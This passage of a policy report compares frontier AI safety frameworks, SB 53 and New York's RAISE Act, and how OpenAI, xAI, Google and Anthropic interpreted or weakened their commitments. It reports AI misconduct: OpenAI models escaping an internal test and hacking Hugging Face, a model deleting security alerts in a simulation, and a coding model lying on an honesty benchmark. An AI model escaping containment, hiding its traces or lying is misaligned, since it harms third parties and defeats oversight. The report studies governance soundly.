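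SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a company manages it, and whether the company follows its framework. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exemption appears to cover only statements, so a company that breaks its framework while sincerely believing it has complied could still owe a penalty for the breach.

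The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, describes framework commitments as legally binding for this reason. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as violating one is still legally unclear.

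Outsiders see only part of the evidence. Companies send California's Office of Emergency Services reports of serious incidents and regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. Both are exempt from the state's public records law, although the office must publish anonymised incident totals every year from 2027. Employees who manage these risks may report violations to the attorney general and are legally protected from retaliation.

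### Getting an exception without a waiver

SB 53's closest equivalent to a waiver is a provision on incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and a company may then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead. If it breaks that rule, it also violates SB 53. The provision does not affect the company's safety framework.

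Suppose that Benchmate, the fictional chemistry model, belongs to a large frontier developer that has promised in its framework to allow thirty days of outside testing before releasing any new model. The testers start late, and the company wants to release Benchmate after ten days. It cannot ask California for a waiver, and it risks a penalty if it goes ahead anyway. It could amend the framework to require ten days and publish a justification, or it could argue that Benchmate is an update to an older model, so the promise does not apply. If its lawyers had written that the company "may" use outside testers "where appropriate", it could release Benchmate after ten days without doing either.

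Only the amendment requires the company to publish a reason, so a count of published justifications would miss the other options. Companies do sometimes read their rules narrowly. For example, OpenAI called a safeguard requirement in its own policy ambiguous when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model in February 2026, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

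Amendments can also reduce how often a company must justify its decisions later. If a company changes "will" to "may" in a promise about testing, it probably has to justify that change once. It can then skip the test for later models without another amendment.

### How New York's law differs

New York rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect. A bill introduced in January (New York State Senate, 2026) replaced the original text with one that follows SB 53 closely, often word for word, and moved the start date from ninety days after the act became law to 1 January 2027. The current version of the framework duties, in the New York Legislature's *Transparency requirements* (April 2026), gives companies the same 30 days as SB 53 to justify a material change and the same grounds for redaction. Like SB 53, the act contains no waiver.

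| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the framework must describe | How the company "approaches" each topic | "In detail" how the company "handles" each topic |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after establishing, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
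| Who receives the reports | The Office of Emergency Services | A dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to make rules |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years, and a share of the office's costs |
| Exempt research bodies | None named | Universities in the state, for academic research, and the Empire AI research consortium |

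A framework that offers outside testing "where appropriate" might satisfy California, but New York could argue that it does not describe in detail how the company handles testing. A company using one framework in both states would have to meet New York's standard. Even so, it could describe in detail a process that leaves every decision to its chief executive.

The New York office's power to make rules may matter more than the wording. The office may consider further reporting and publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. It might be able to require companies to publish a log of changes with each new framework, without waiting for the legislature to amend the act. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws.

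### One document for the law and another for the company's own policy

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep two safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and other regulations, in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. It kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, which Anthropic says reflects its view of best practice, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements".

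OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to satisfy both SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called its older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The announcement did not mention Anthropic's arrangement, so there is no direct evidence that OpenAI used it as a precedent.

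OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains why the company also wants a separate Preparedness Framework. OpenAI uses the Preparedness Framework to develop the science of managing severe risks and to record its changing practices, so it may define catastrophic risk differently from the law and does not depend on the law's computing thresholds. These are reasonable grounds for a voluntary policy, because a dangerous model might need fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and a company that followed only the legal definition could overlook it.

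The same reasons do not explain why the legal framework should promise less. A company can owe up to $1 million for breaking a promise in that framework, which gives it a motive to put demanding promises elsewhere. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges that detailed commitments may expose companies to liability, but argues that frameworks are supposed to provide this accountability.

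OpenAI's two documents treat outside testing of safeguards differently. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to working with third parties to evaluate safeguards if OpenAI considers this necessary and "high quality third-party testing is available". In the legal document, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", and that this "may include" stress tests of its safeguards.

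Both versions leave the decision to OpenAI, so the difference is small. But if OpenAI released a powerful model without an outside test, a critic could cite the voluntary text and ask whether the company had judged the test unnecessary or had found no good tester. The legal text sets no conditions for a critic to ask about. The legal document is firmer on security, where OpenAI says it validates its controls through external assessments, including audits and penetration tests.

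The two documents also differ on who can overrule management. The Preparedness Framework lets the board reverse a decision to release a model. The legal document gives a board committee oversight of material changes to the framework and refers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more on release decisions. It is unclear whether that reference makes anything in the appendix binding.

Gallagher criticises Anthropic more strongly on behalf of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. She calls the Frontier Compliance Framework "significantly thinner" than the Responsible Scaling Policy because it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding protections to them. She thinks Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to comply with, so an auditor would probably find that the company had complied. She fears that if the company with the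 strongest reputation for safety responds to the law by committing to as little as possible, others will do the same.

The arrangement also affects which changes a company has to justify. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. The promise was in its voluntary policy, so SB 53's duty to publish a justification within 30 days apparently did not apply. Anthropic published a long explanation anyway. SB 53 still applies to the voluntary policy in part, because its ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

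### How much the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by researchers at the AI risk management group SaferAI, is the most detailed comparison of what companies promise. The researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, which they based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises the people responsible, with the four areas weighted equally. Companies scored higher for writing "we will" than for writing "we may consider". Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two others checked all 780 scores for consistency.

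Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Low scores are partly a result of the benchmark, since companies in a young field may not yet know how to do everything that a nuclear operator does. But a company that adopted the best provision from the twelve frameworks for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The two highest scores went to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the companies now treat as voluntary. The researchers scored Anthropic's policy instead of its compliance framework because they considered the policy more comprehensive. The results may therefore overstate what California can enforce against either company.

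The scores also measure only what companies wrote, so a company that ignored its own detailed promises would score well, while one with careful staff and a short document would score badly. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the research, and both weakened some commitments without a clear justification. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside teams test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had said it would update its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough, through further testing and revised threat models. In the next version it wrote only that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". It also replaced the names of three internal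 review councils with "appropriate governance function" and added a provision that lets it consider marginal risk relative to competitors when deciding whether to release a model.

Two companies are too few to establish a trend, though Zhu's larger comparison also suggests one. Both revisions came before SB 53 took effect, so they don't test its 30-day rule.

### Should the law prescribe more?

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has said that not prescribing what companies must do is arguably a strength of SB 53. As Gallagher summarises his case, AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so people who understand the technology should lead. If a legislature had fixed a particular test for dangerous capabilities in 2025, companies might have been running an obsolete test in 2026 and neglecting a better one.

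*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, gives a related defence. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so California trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. Legislators can later use the evidence to write better laws. The report accepts that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed a framework should be, and that the state must strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI. For now, SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification, because it does not require an independent audit of whether a company followed its framework.

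Gallagher thinks Ball is probably right that policymakers should not write the technical standards, but she objects to letting the companies that have to meet the standards write them. Her model is financial accounting, in which an independent board of experts writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. She also doubts that the penalties deter anyone. She reports annual revenue of nearly $20 billion for Anthropic, which at that rate would earn the maximum fine for one violation in about 26 minutes.

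Ball's argument works best for technical details, such as which test to run or what score counts as dangerous. It is less persuasive for procedural duties. A requirement to list every weakened commitment, or to publish the reason before the change takes effect, would not become obsolete when a new model came out. California could add both requirements and still let companies choose their own tests.

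### Enforcement by December 2026

In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It was the first prominent incident since SB 53 took effect, but the state said it did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A company generally has to report an incident only if someone dies or is injured, the harm reaches the catastrophic scale, or a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto his earlier, broader bill.

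Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed the company.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that poor security made the attack "entirely foreseeable" and that the company misled the public about how unsafe its products are (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but California's general consumer-protection law also covers misleading the public, so the suit alone doesn't show that the state is enforcing the duty to follow a published framework. California appears not to have collected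 any penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026.

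## OpenAI, Google and xAI: releases that turned on how a rule was read

A company that writes its own safety rules can openly use an escape clause to depart from a rule, or it can interpret the rule so that it needs no exception. OpenAI has had an escape clause since April 2025 and appears never to have used it. OpenAI, Google and xAI have each released a model after interpreting one of their own rules in a way that critics disputed.

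### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold could significantly increase an existing risk, and OpenAI promises not to deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk. A model at the "Critical" threshold could create a new kind of threat, so it needs safeguards even during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, assesses whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's top management makes the final decision.

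Under the escape clause, if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, subject to four conditions.

OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this. The framework sets no method for doing so and does not require anyone outside OpenAI to agree. OpenAI could test a rival's public model for dangerous capabilities fairly easily, but it would have more trouble finding out which safeguards the rival uses internally, such as monitoring of suspicious accounts.

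OpenAI, which makes the assessment itself, must also conclude that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This is the marginal-risk argument, and it is weaker if OpenAI's model is cheaper, easier to use or more widely available than the rival's, because it would reach people the rival's does not.

The clause requires OpenAI to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. The framework sets no deadline for this and does not require OpenAI to give reasons. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement published with the framework, lists the acknowledgement among the things the company would do "first", which suggests that OpenAI would tell the public before changing the safeguards.

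Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. The level of protection required therefore depends on the rival's safeguards. If another company released a dangerous model with no safeguards, almost any protection would be more protective, and only the condition about overall risk would constrain OpenAI.

OpenAI had not acknowledged using the clause by early December 2026. Since a valid use has to be public, this is fairly good evidence that it hadn't used it. OpenAI defended its first release rated High in cybersecurity, in February, and its first rated Critical, in September, by arguing that its safeguards were sufficient. It did not point to a rival in either case.

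But OpenAI can take rivals into account without the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models and what is publicly known about their safeguards. None of the four conditions applies at that step. The group could decide that a rival's release had made weaker safeguards sufficient, and OpenAI would then have no adjustment to acknowledge. There is no sign that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to tell if it had.

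### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of "in conjunction with"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, and OpenAI did so because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached it. But the model had passed all three sets of tests that OpenAI used as warning signs. In one set, it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor.

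If a model reaches High capability in cybersecurity, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to tighten security, protect against misuse before releasing the model and contribute to cyberdefence. It also requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems.

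OpenAI put safeguards against misuse in place but did not claim to have met the misalignment requirement. It had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for five months. OpenAI wrote that this monitoring was not in real time, so it could not prevent harm in the way a formal report on internal safeguards would need to show.

OpenAI explained in a note that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It could be read as requiring misalignment safeguards for internal use of any High cybersecurity model. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that it would make this clearer in future versions. The framework describes long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction.

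The words "in conjunction with" do appear in the framework, but in the table column that describes the risk. The next column, which lists the required safeguards, does not mention autonomy.

The framework's text partly supports OpenAI's reading. The safeguards are meant to address the risk in the neighbouring column, which is partly that a model escapes oversight, and that would be hard for a model that cannot act alone for long. The first step in the framework's procedure for choosing safeguards is also to consider how the risk could arise in the specific deployment.

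Other parts of the framework support the critics. The misalignment requirement already has one condition, large-scale internal deployment, and a reader would expect any second condition to appear beside it. The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. On that reading, OpenAI should have made and supported the argument in a safeguards report, rather than using the model's supposed lack of autonomy as a reason for not needing the safeguards.

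A separate entry on long-range autonomy calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report whenever a model is High or Critical in any tracked category, which on its face would cover GPT-5.3-Codex. But the entry is in a table of "potential" responses to each capability, so OpenAI could say that it applies only once a model has long-range autonomy.

### The evidence on autonomy

Even on OpenAI's reading, the release depended on GPT-5.3-Codex lacking long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test or threshold for such autonomy. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests models on tasks they carry out by typing commands into a computer. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

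Some of the outside tests in the system card support OpenAI. The security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a set of multi-stage attack scenarios. In other tests by Irregular, the model often gave up or asked for hints, despite instructions not to.

Other results in the same document are less reassuring. OpenAI wrote that the simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw GPT-5.3-Codex still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. In one simulation, the model set off security alerts, found a key to the alert system and deleted the alerts. The testers had told it to attack, so this provides little evidence about what the model would do unprompted, but it is relevant to how much the model could do without help.

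OpenAI also used a different standard of proof for each capability. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that capability yet. Without a robust test, OpenAI could hardly have ruled out autonomy either. The two capabilities also overlap, since one way for a model to reach the High threshold is to automate a cyber operation from start to finish. Even if long-range autonomy demands more, such as deceiving people when an attack requires it, that would justify a separate test but not a more lenient standard of proof.

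The Midas Project, the watchdog group for which Gallagher writes, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53. It argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group said that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher, the AI writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler came to the same view.

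OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

The critics' reading fits the text better. OpenAI's reading is a reasonable account of the rule's purpose, and a revised framework could sensibly adopt it. But OpenAI wrote the rule, found the ambiguity when the rule first applied, and resolved it in its own favour. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, though whether they would treat a safety framework that way is not settled.

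OpenAI also had some warning that the wording was weak. Months earlier, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) had argued in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the framework did not bind the company to any mitigation practices.

### Whether the July 2026 models were "Critical"

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity, and the other was an unreleased research prototype.

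The incident reopened the February dispute. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that the models had acted on their own for days. By OpenAI's own reading, High cyber capability combined with long-range autonomy required misalignment safeguards, and Johnston asked where those safeguards were. His question appears in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), an article on whether the models had crossed OpenAI's red lines.

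OpenAI could answer that a test is not a "large-scale internal deployment", though it does not seem to have said so. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that the company's monitoring had focused on internal deployments and major training runs, and had not covered every training run or other use in which a model could use tools. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards on its public products at the time would probably have prevented the incident. If that is right, OpenAI already had safeguards that would probably have worked but had not applied them to this test.

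Critics also asked whether the models had reached the Critical threshold. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model can do so in either of two ways:

- It finds and develops working exploits for unknown flaws, "of all severity levels", in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention.
- It devises and carries out new strategies for attacking well-protected targets, from start to finish, when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

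For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The Critical threshold therefore determined whether OpenAI had to stop work on its most capable models.

Johnston thought that, on a plain reading, the July models met the Critical threshold, because they had tried several ways into Hugging Face and chained together more than one unknown flaw. Calvin thought the prototype looked Critical too. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. But Johnston also saw how OpenAI could disagree, since the phrase "of all severity levels" might require more serious flaws than the models had used, such as one giving control over a computer's operating system.

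OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. A spokesperson promised a thorough review, with external advisers and oversight from the board's safety committee, followed by a technical report.

The report came out on 26 August, along with a longer analysis by two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the findings on how the attack happened, why the models carried it out and why OpenAI took a week to notice. It mentions no finding on whether the models were Critical. OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, so they may not have considered how OpenAI should have classified the models.

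OpenAI answered indirectly, in announcements about a different model. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a forthcoming model that had no part in the July incident, and that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical and called it the first model at that level. OpenAI had therefore not designated either of the July models as Critical, but it did not explain why in the announcements, or say whether it had ever assessed the prototype.

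OpenAI's evidence on Astra fits Johnston's guess about the first route. The company reported that Astra had broken out of a protected web browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. If OpenAI expects evidence of that kind, it may have had good grounds for rating GPT-5.6 Sol as High. The second route is harder to dismiss. The July models had test problems to solve, and they themselves came up with the plan to attack another company. OpenAI might argue that the strategy was not new or the target was not well protected. The framework defines neither term, and without a published reason nobody can check which argument OpenAI relied on.

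### A partial pause and an unrevised framework

After the July incident, OpenAI paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered. A company looking for the least demanding reading of its rules might have avoided both the delays and the extra computing.

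OpenAI did not describe the pause as the halt that the framework requires for a Critical model, and it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. In February, it had treated a model as High because it could not rule out that the model met the High threshold. In August, it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold, but it did not stop all development. The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, so whether OpenAI broke the rule depends on when it did that. It published a list of new controls on 7 August and a fuller account on 1 September, four days after restarting the largest run, but it may have specified the safeguards internally before either date.

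The legal position had also changed since February, because OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53 in May. Its highest cyber tier is defined almost the same way as the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold. But where the Preparedness Framework requires a halt, the SB 53 framework allows OpenAI to approve continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable. The halt that critics were asking about in July was therefore a voluntary promise.

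In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August 2026, it announced that it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards throughout training and deployment, and *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that the rewriting was under way. The announcement of Astra on 1 September still used the 2025 definition of Critical, and OpenAI released the model two days later. No revised framework appears to have come out by early December. OpenAI therefore released its first Critical model under a framework it had already said it would revise. This broke no promise, because OpenAI had only said that it expected to update the framework first.

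### A limit on lying that did not apply to a coding model

xAI and Google have also relied on disputed readings of their frameworks. The details of both cases come from Gallagher, whose group criticises these companies, and who mostly paraphrases their explanations.

xAI published its first full framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. By Gallagher's account, the company would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. This was an unusually clear rule, because anyone who knew a model's score could check whether xAI had followed it. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company's explanation was that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit did not apply.

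As Gallagher describes xAI's limit, it had no exemption for coding models, and xAI in effect created one when it released the model. An exemption might be justified, because a benchmark that tests whether a model lies in conversation may not show much about how it edits a program. Gallagher answers that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts on a computer than in one that only chats. For example, a coding model that misreports which tests it ran could leave its user with faulty software and no reason to check it. If xAI believed that the benchmark did not suit coding models, it could have said so in the framework a week earlier.

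xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just under the limit. That complied with the rule. The score alone does not show whether xAI had made the model more honest in general or had only improved its performance on the test.

### An old evaluation for an updated Deep Think

Google's case depended on whether a product was new. On 12 February 2026, the company released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the standard Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

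The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any safety documentation for the updated Deep Think. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google said it had run further safety evaluations, which confirmed that it could safely launch the model. Seven days after the Deep Think update, the company released Gemini 3.1 Pro, this time with separate safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, and that people had therefore been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

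Gallagher's inference is plausible but not proven. Her comparison of scores may also exaggerate the update, because it compares the new Deep Think with the standard model rather than the previous Deep Think. But Google's explanation has a problem even if the underlying model was the old one, because the promise, as Gallagher quotes it, depends on how much an update improves performance. A company can improve performance without changing the underlying model, for example by letting it reason for longer. If Google did run further evaluations before the launch, it may have kept the substance of its promise, but the public learned of those evaluations only because a watchdog asked twice.

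### Invoking a clause and announcing a reading

OpenAI could have treated the missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex as an exception to its rules, but it could have used the adjustment clause only if a rival had released a similar model with weaker safeguards. Announcing an interpretation of the rule required much less than meeting that condition.

| | Invoking the adjustment clause | Announcing a reading, as with GPT-5.3-Codex |
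|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI admits | It is changing a requirement | Its wording was unclear |
| What has to happen first | A rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Nothing outside OpenAI |
| What OpenAI has to find | The change does not meaningfully increase overall risk | The rule never required the safeguard in this case |
| Minimum protection | More than the rival has | None |
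| Evidence it has to share | Information showing that its safeguards are stronger than the rival's | None specific to the reading |
| Which models it affects | Those in the same area of capability | Every later model that fits the reading |

A company that wants to release a model on schedule has good reason to prefer the second column. US agencies can similarly either waive a safeguard or find that a system is not high-impact, and they too have mostly avoided waivers. These few company cases do not show that OpenAI reinterpreted its rules because of the conditions on its clause. OpenAI may have believed that the safeguards were unnecessary, in which case it would not have looked for an exception.

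Companies have to interpret their rules, and an interpretation is not suspect merely because it favours the company. It is more credible if the company publishes it before it has a model to release and follows it even when doing so is burdensome. OpenAI failed the first of these tests in February but has done better on the second. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the framework required internal safeguards for Astra because of its cyber capabilities and "ability to act autonomously". The framework already required safeguards during the development of any Critical model, autonomous or not, so OpenAI had no need to mention autonomy. The mention suggests that, seven months later, the February reading has become OpenAI's usual way of stating the rule, though it has not amended the text.

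OpenAI's note on GPT-5.3-Codex was the most open of the companies' explanations. OpenAI identified the disputed wording and stated its intended meaning, so critics could compare both with the framework within days. It published no comparable reading of the Critical threshold in July, when the interpretation mattered more. Google explained itself only when asked.

No one outside the company could reject its reading of the rule before the release in any of these cases. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision on whether an unclear case is covered, but the group consists of OpenAI's own leaders. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released.

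## Anthropic: from a conditional pause to published risk reports

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any AI company. Until 2026 the policy contained an escape clause, which Anthropic appears never to have used. Instead, the company revised the policy eight times by July 2026. In the largest revision, made in February 2026, it dropped an implied promise to pause development if it could not keep risks acceptably low. It now publishes regular reports in which it must explain why it is going ahead.

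### An emergency clause becomes a competitor clause

The first version (Anthropic, 2023) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels used for dangerous pathogens. Each level matched dangerous capabilities with the protections they required. Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models, or delay their release, if its models advanced faster than its protections, until the protections caught up. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

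Anthropic allowed for one exception, saying it could imagine substantially loosening the restrictions in "a situation of extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help to stop it. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would present its case publicly as far as possible.

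In a footnote, Anthropic rejected the argument that, under ordinary competition, a model is acceptable if it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. To avoid a "race to the bottom", it would judge a model's danger against a world without other companies' language models. If those models posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

Thirteen months later, Anthropic adopted much of the argument it had rejected. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, the second version of the policy, of October 2024, broadened the clause. In the later *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the clause allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections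 and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The stated reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In return, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

The new clause no longer required a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe, and Anthropic no longer had to consult a government before using it. The policy's changelog describes the most notable changes of October 2024 under eleven headings, none of which mentions the broader clause. Anyone who relied on the changelog would have missed it, and Zhu found the same problem with many companies' accounts of their revisions.

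### Four lapses and a longer deadline

In October 2024, Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed four ways it had fallen short. The list is on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026).

| What the first version required | What Anthropic did | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous capabilities every three months | Finished a round of tests three days late | The interval became six months |
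| Test autonomy with the placeholder tasks named in the policy | Used different tasks without updating the policy, whose wording was ambiguous | The new version resolved the ambiguity |
| Test with nearly the best available methods for drawing out a model's abilities | Left some basic methods out of some tests | Anthropic began to track such gaps |
| Design tests with a sixfold safety buffer | Did not design the tests in one domain to establish the buffer | The new version dropped the specific figure |

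The buffer protected against a model passing a danger threshold between tests. Anthropic tested whenever a model's effective computing power (a measure that also counts better methods) had grown fourfold. Each test was supposed to show that a model was nearing the threshold while it still needed six times as much effective computing power to reach it. Anthropic later said that nobody could yet estimate such a buffer with confidence.

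Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. That is plausible for a three-day delay, which few companies would have disclosed. But after three of the four lapses, Anthropic changed the rule so that the same conduct would no longer break it, or would break it less clearly. One lesson it drew was that its policy needed "more flexibility".

Anthropic lengthened the testing interval to six months, which was more than the lapse required. It explained that the extra three days had allowed better tests and that a longer interval would avoid rushed ones, but a two-week grace period would have been enough for that. The changelog gives a better reason for six months: the shorter cycle had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly. That would have been a reason for the change even if the tests had been on time.

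### Fewer insiders in a security standard

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, the level it was about to use for the first time. Eight days later, it activated the ASL-3 protections when it released its model Claude Opus 4.

The standard concerns the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. Before the change, the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, whom a footnote defined as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covered employees without such access, who are presumably the least able to steal the weights.

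Anthropic called this a minor revision. It said that the weapons threshold was about large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through jailbreaking than theft, and that relatively few employees could steal the weights. Both points are reasonable, but a single employee who posted the weights online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model, and Anthropic could not take it back.

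There is no evidence that Anthropic would have failed the older standard. If it had, the policy allowed a form of waiver. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of applying the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Without such measures, Anthropic would have had to delete the weights. Because the company amended the standard first, it did not have to show that it met the old wording or that a substitute was just as good. The amendment followed the policy's own procedure, which requires board approval and publication before a change takes effect, and Anthropic posted a marked-up copy.

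### What version 3.0 took out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risk acceptable. Williams and Freund took this to imply that Anthropic would pause whenever it could not provide those safeguards. In February 2026, the company removed this language from the policy.

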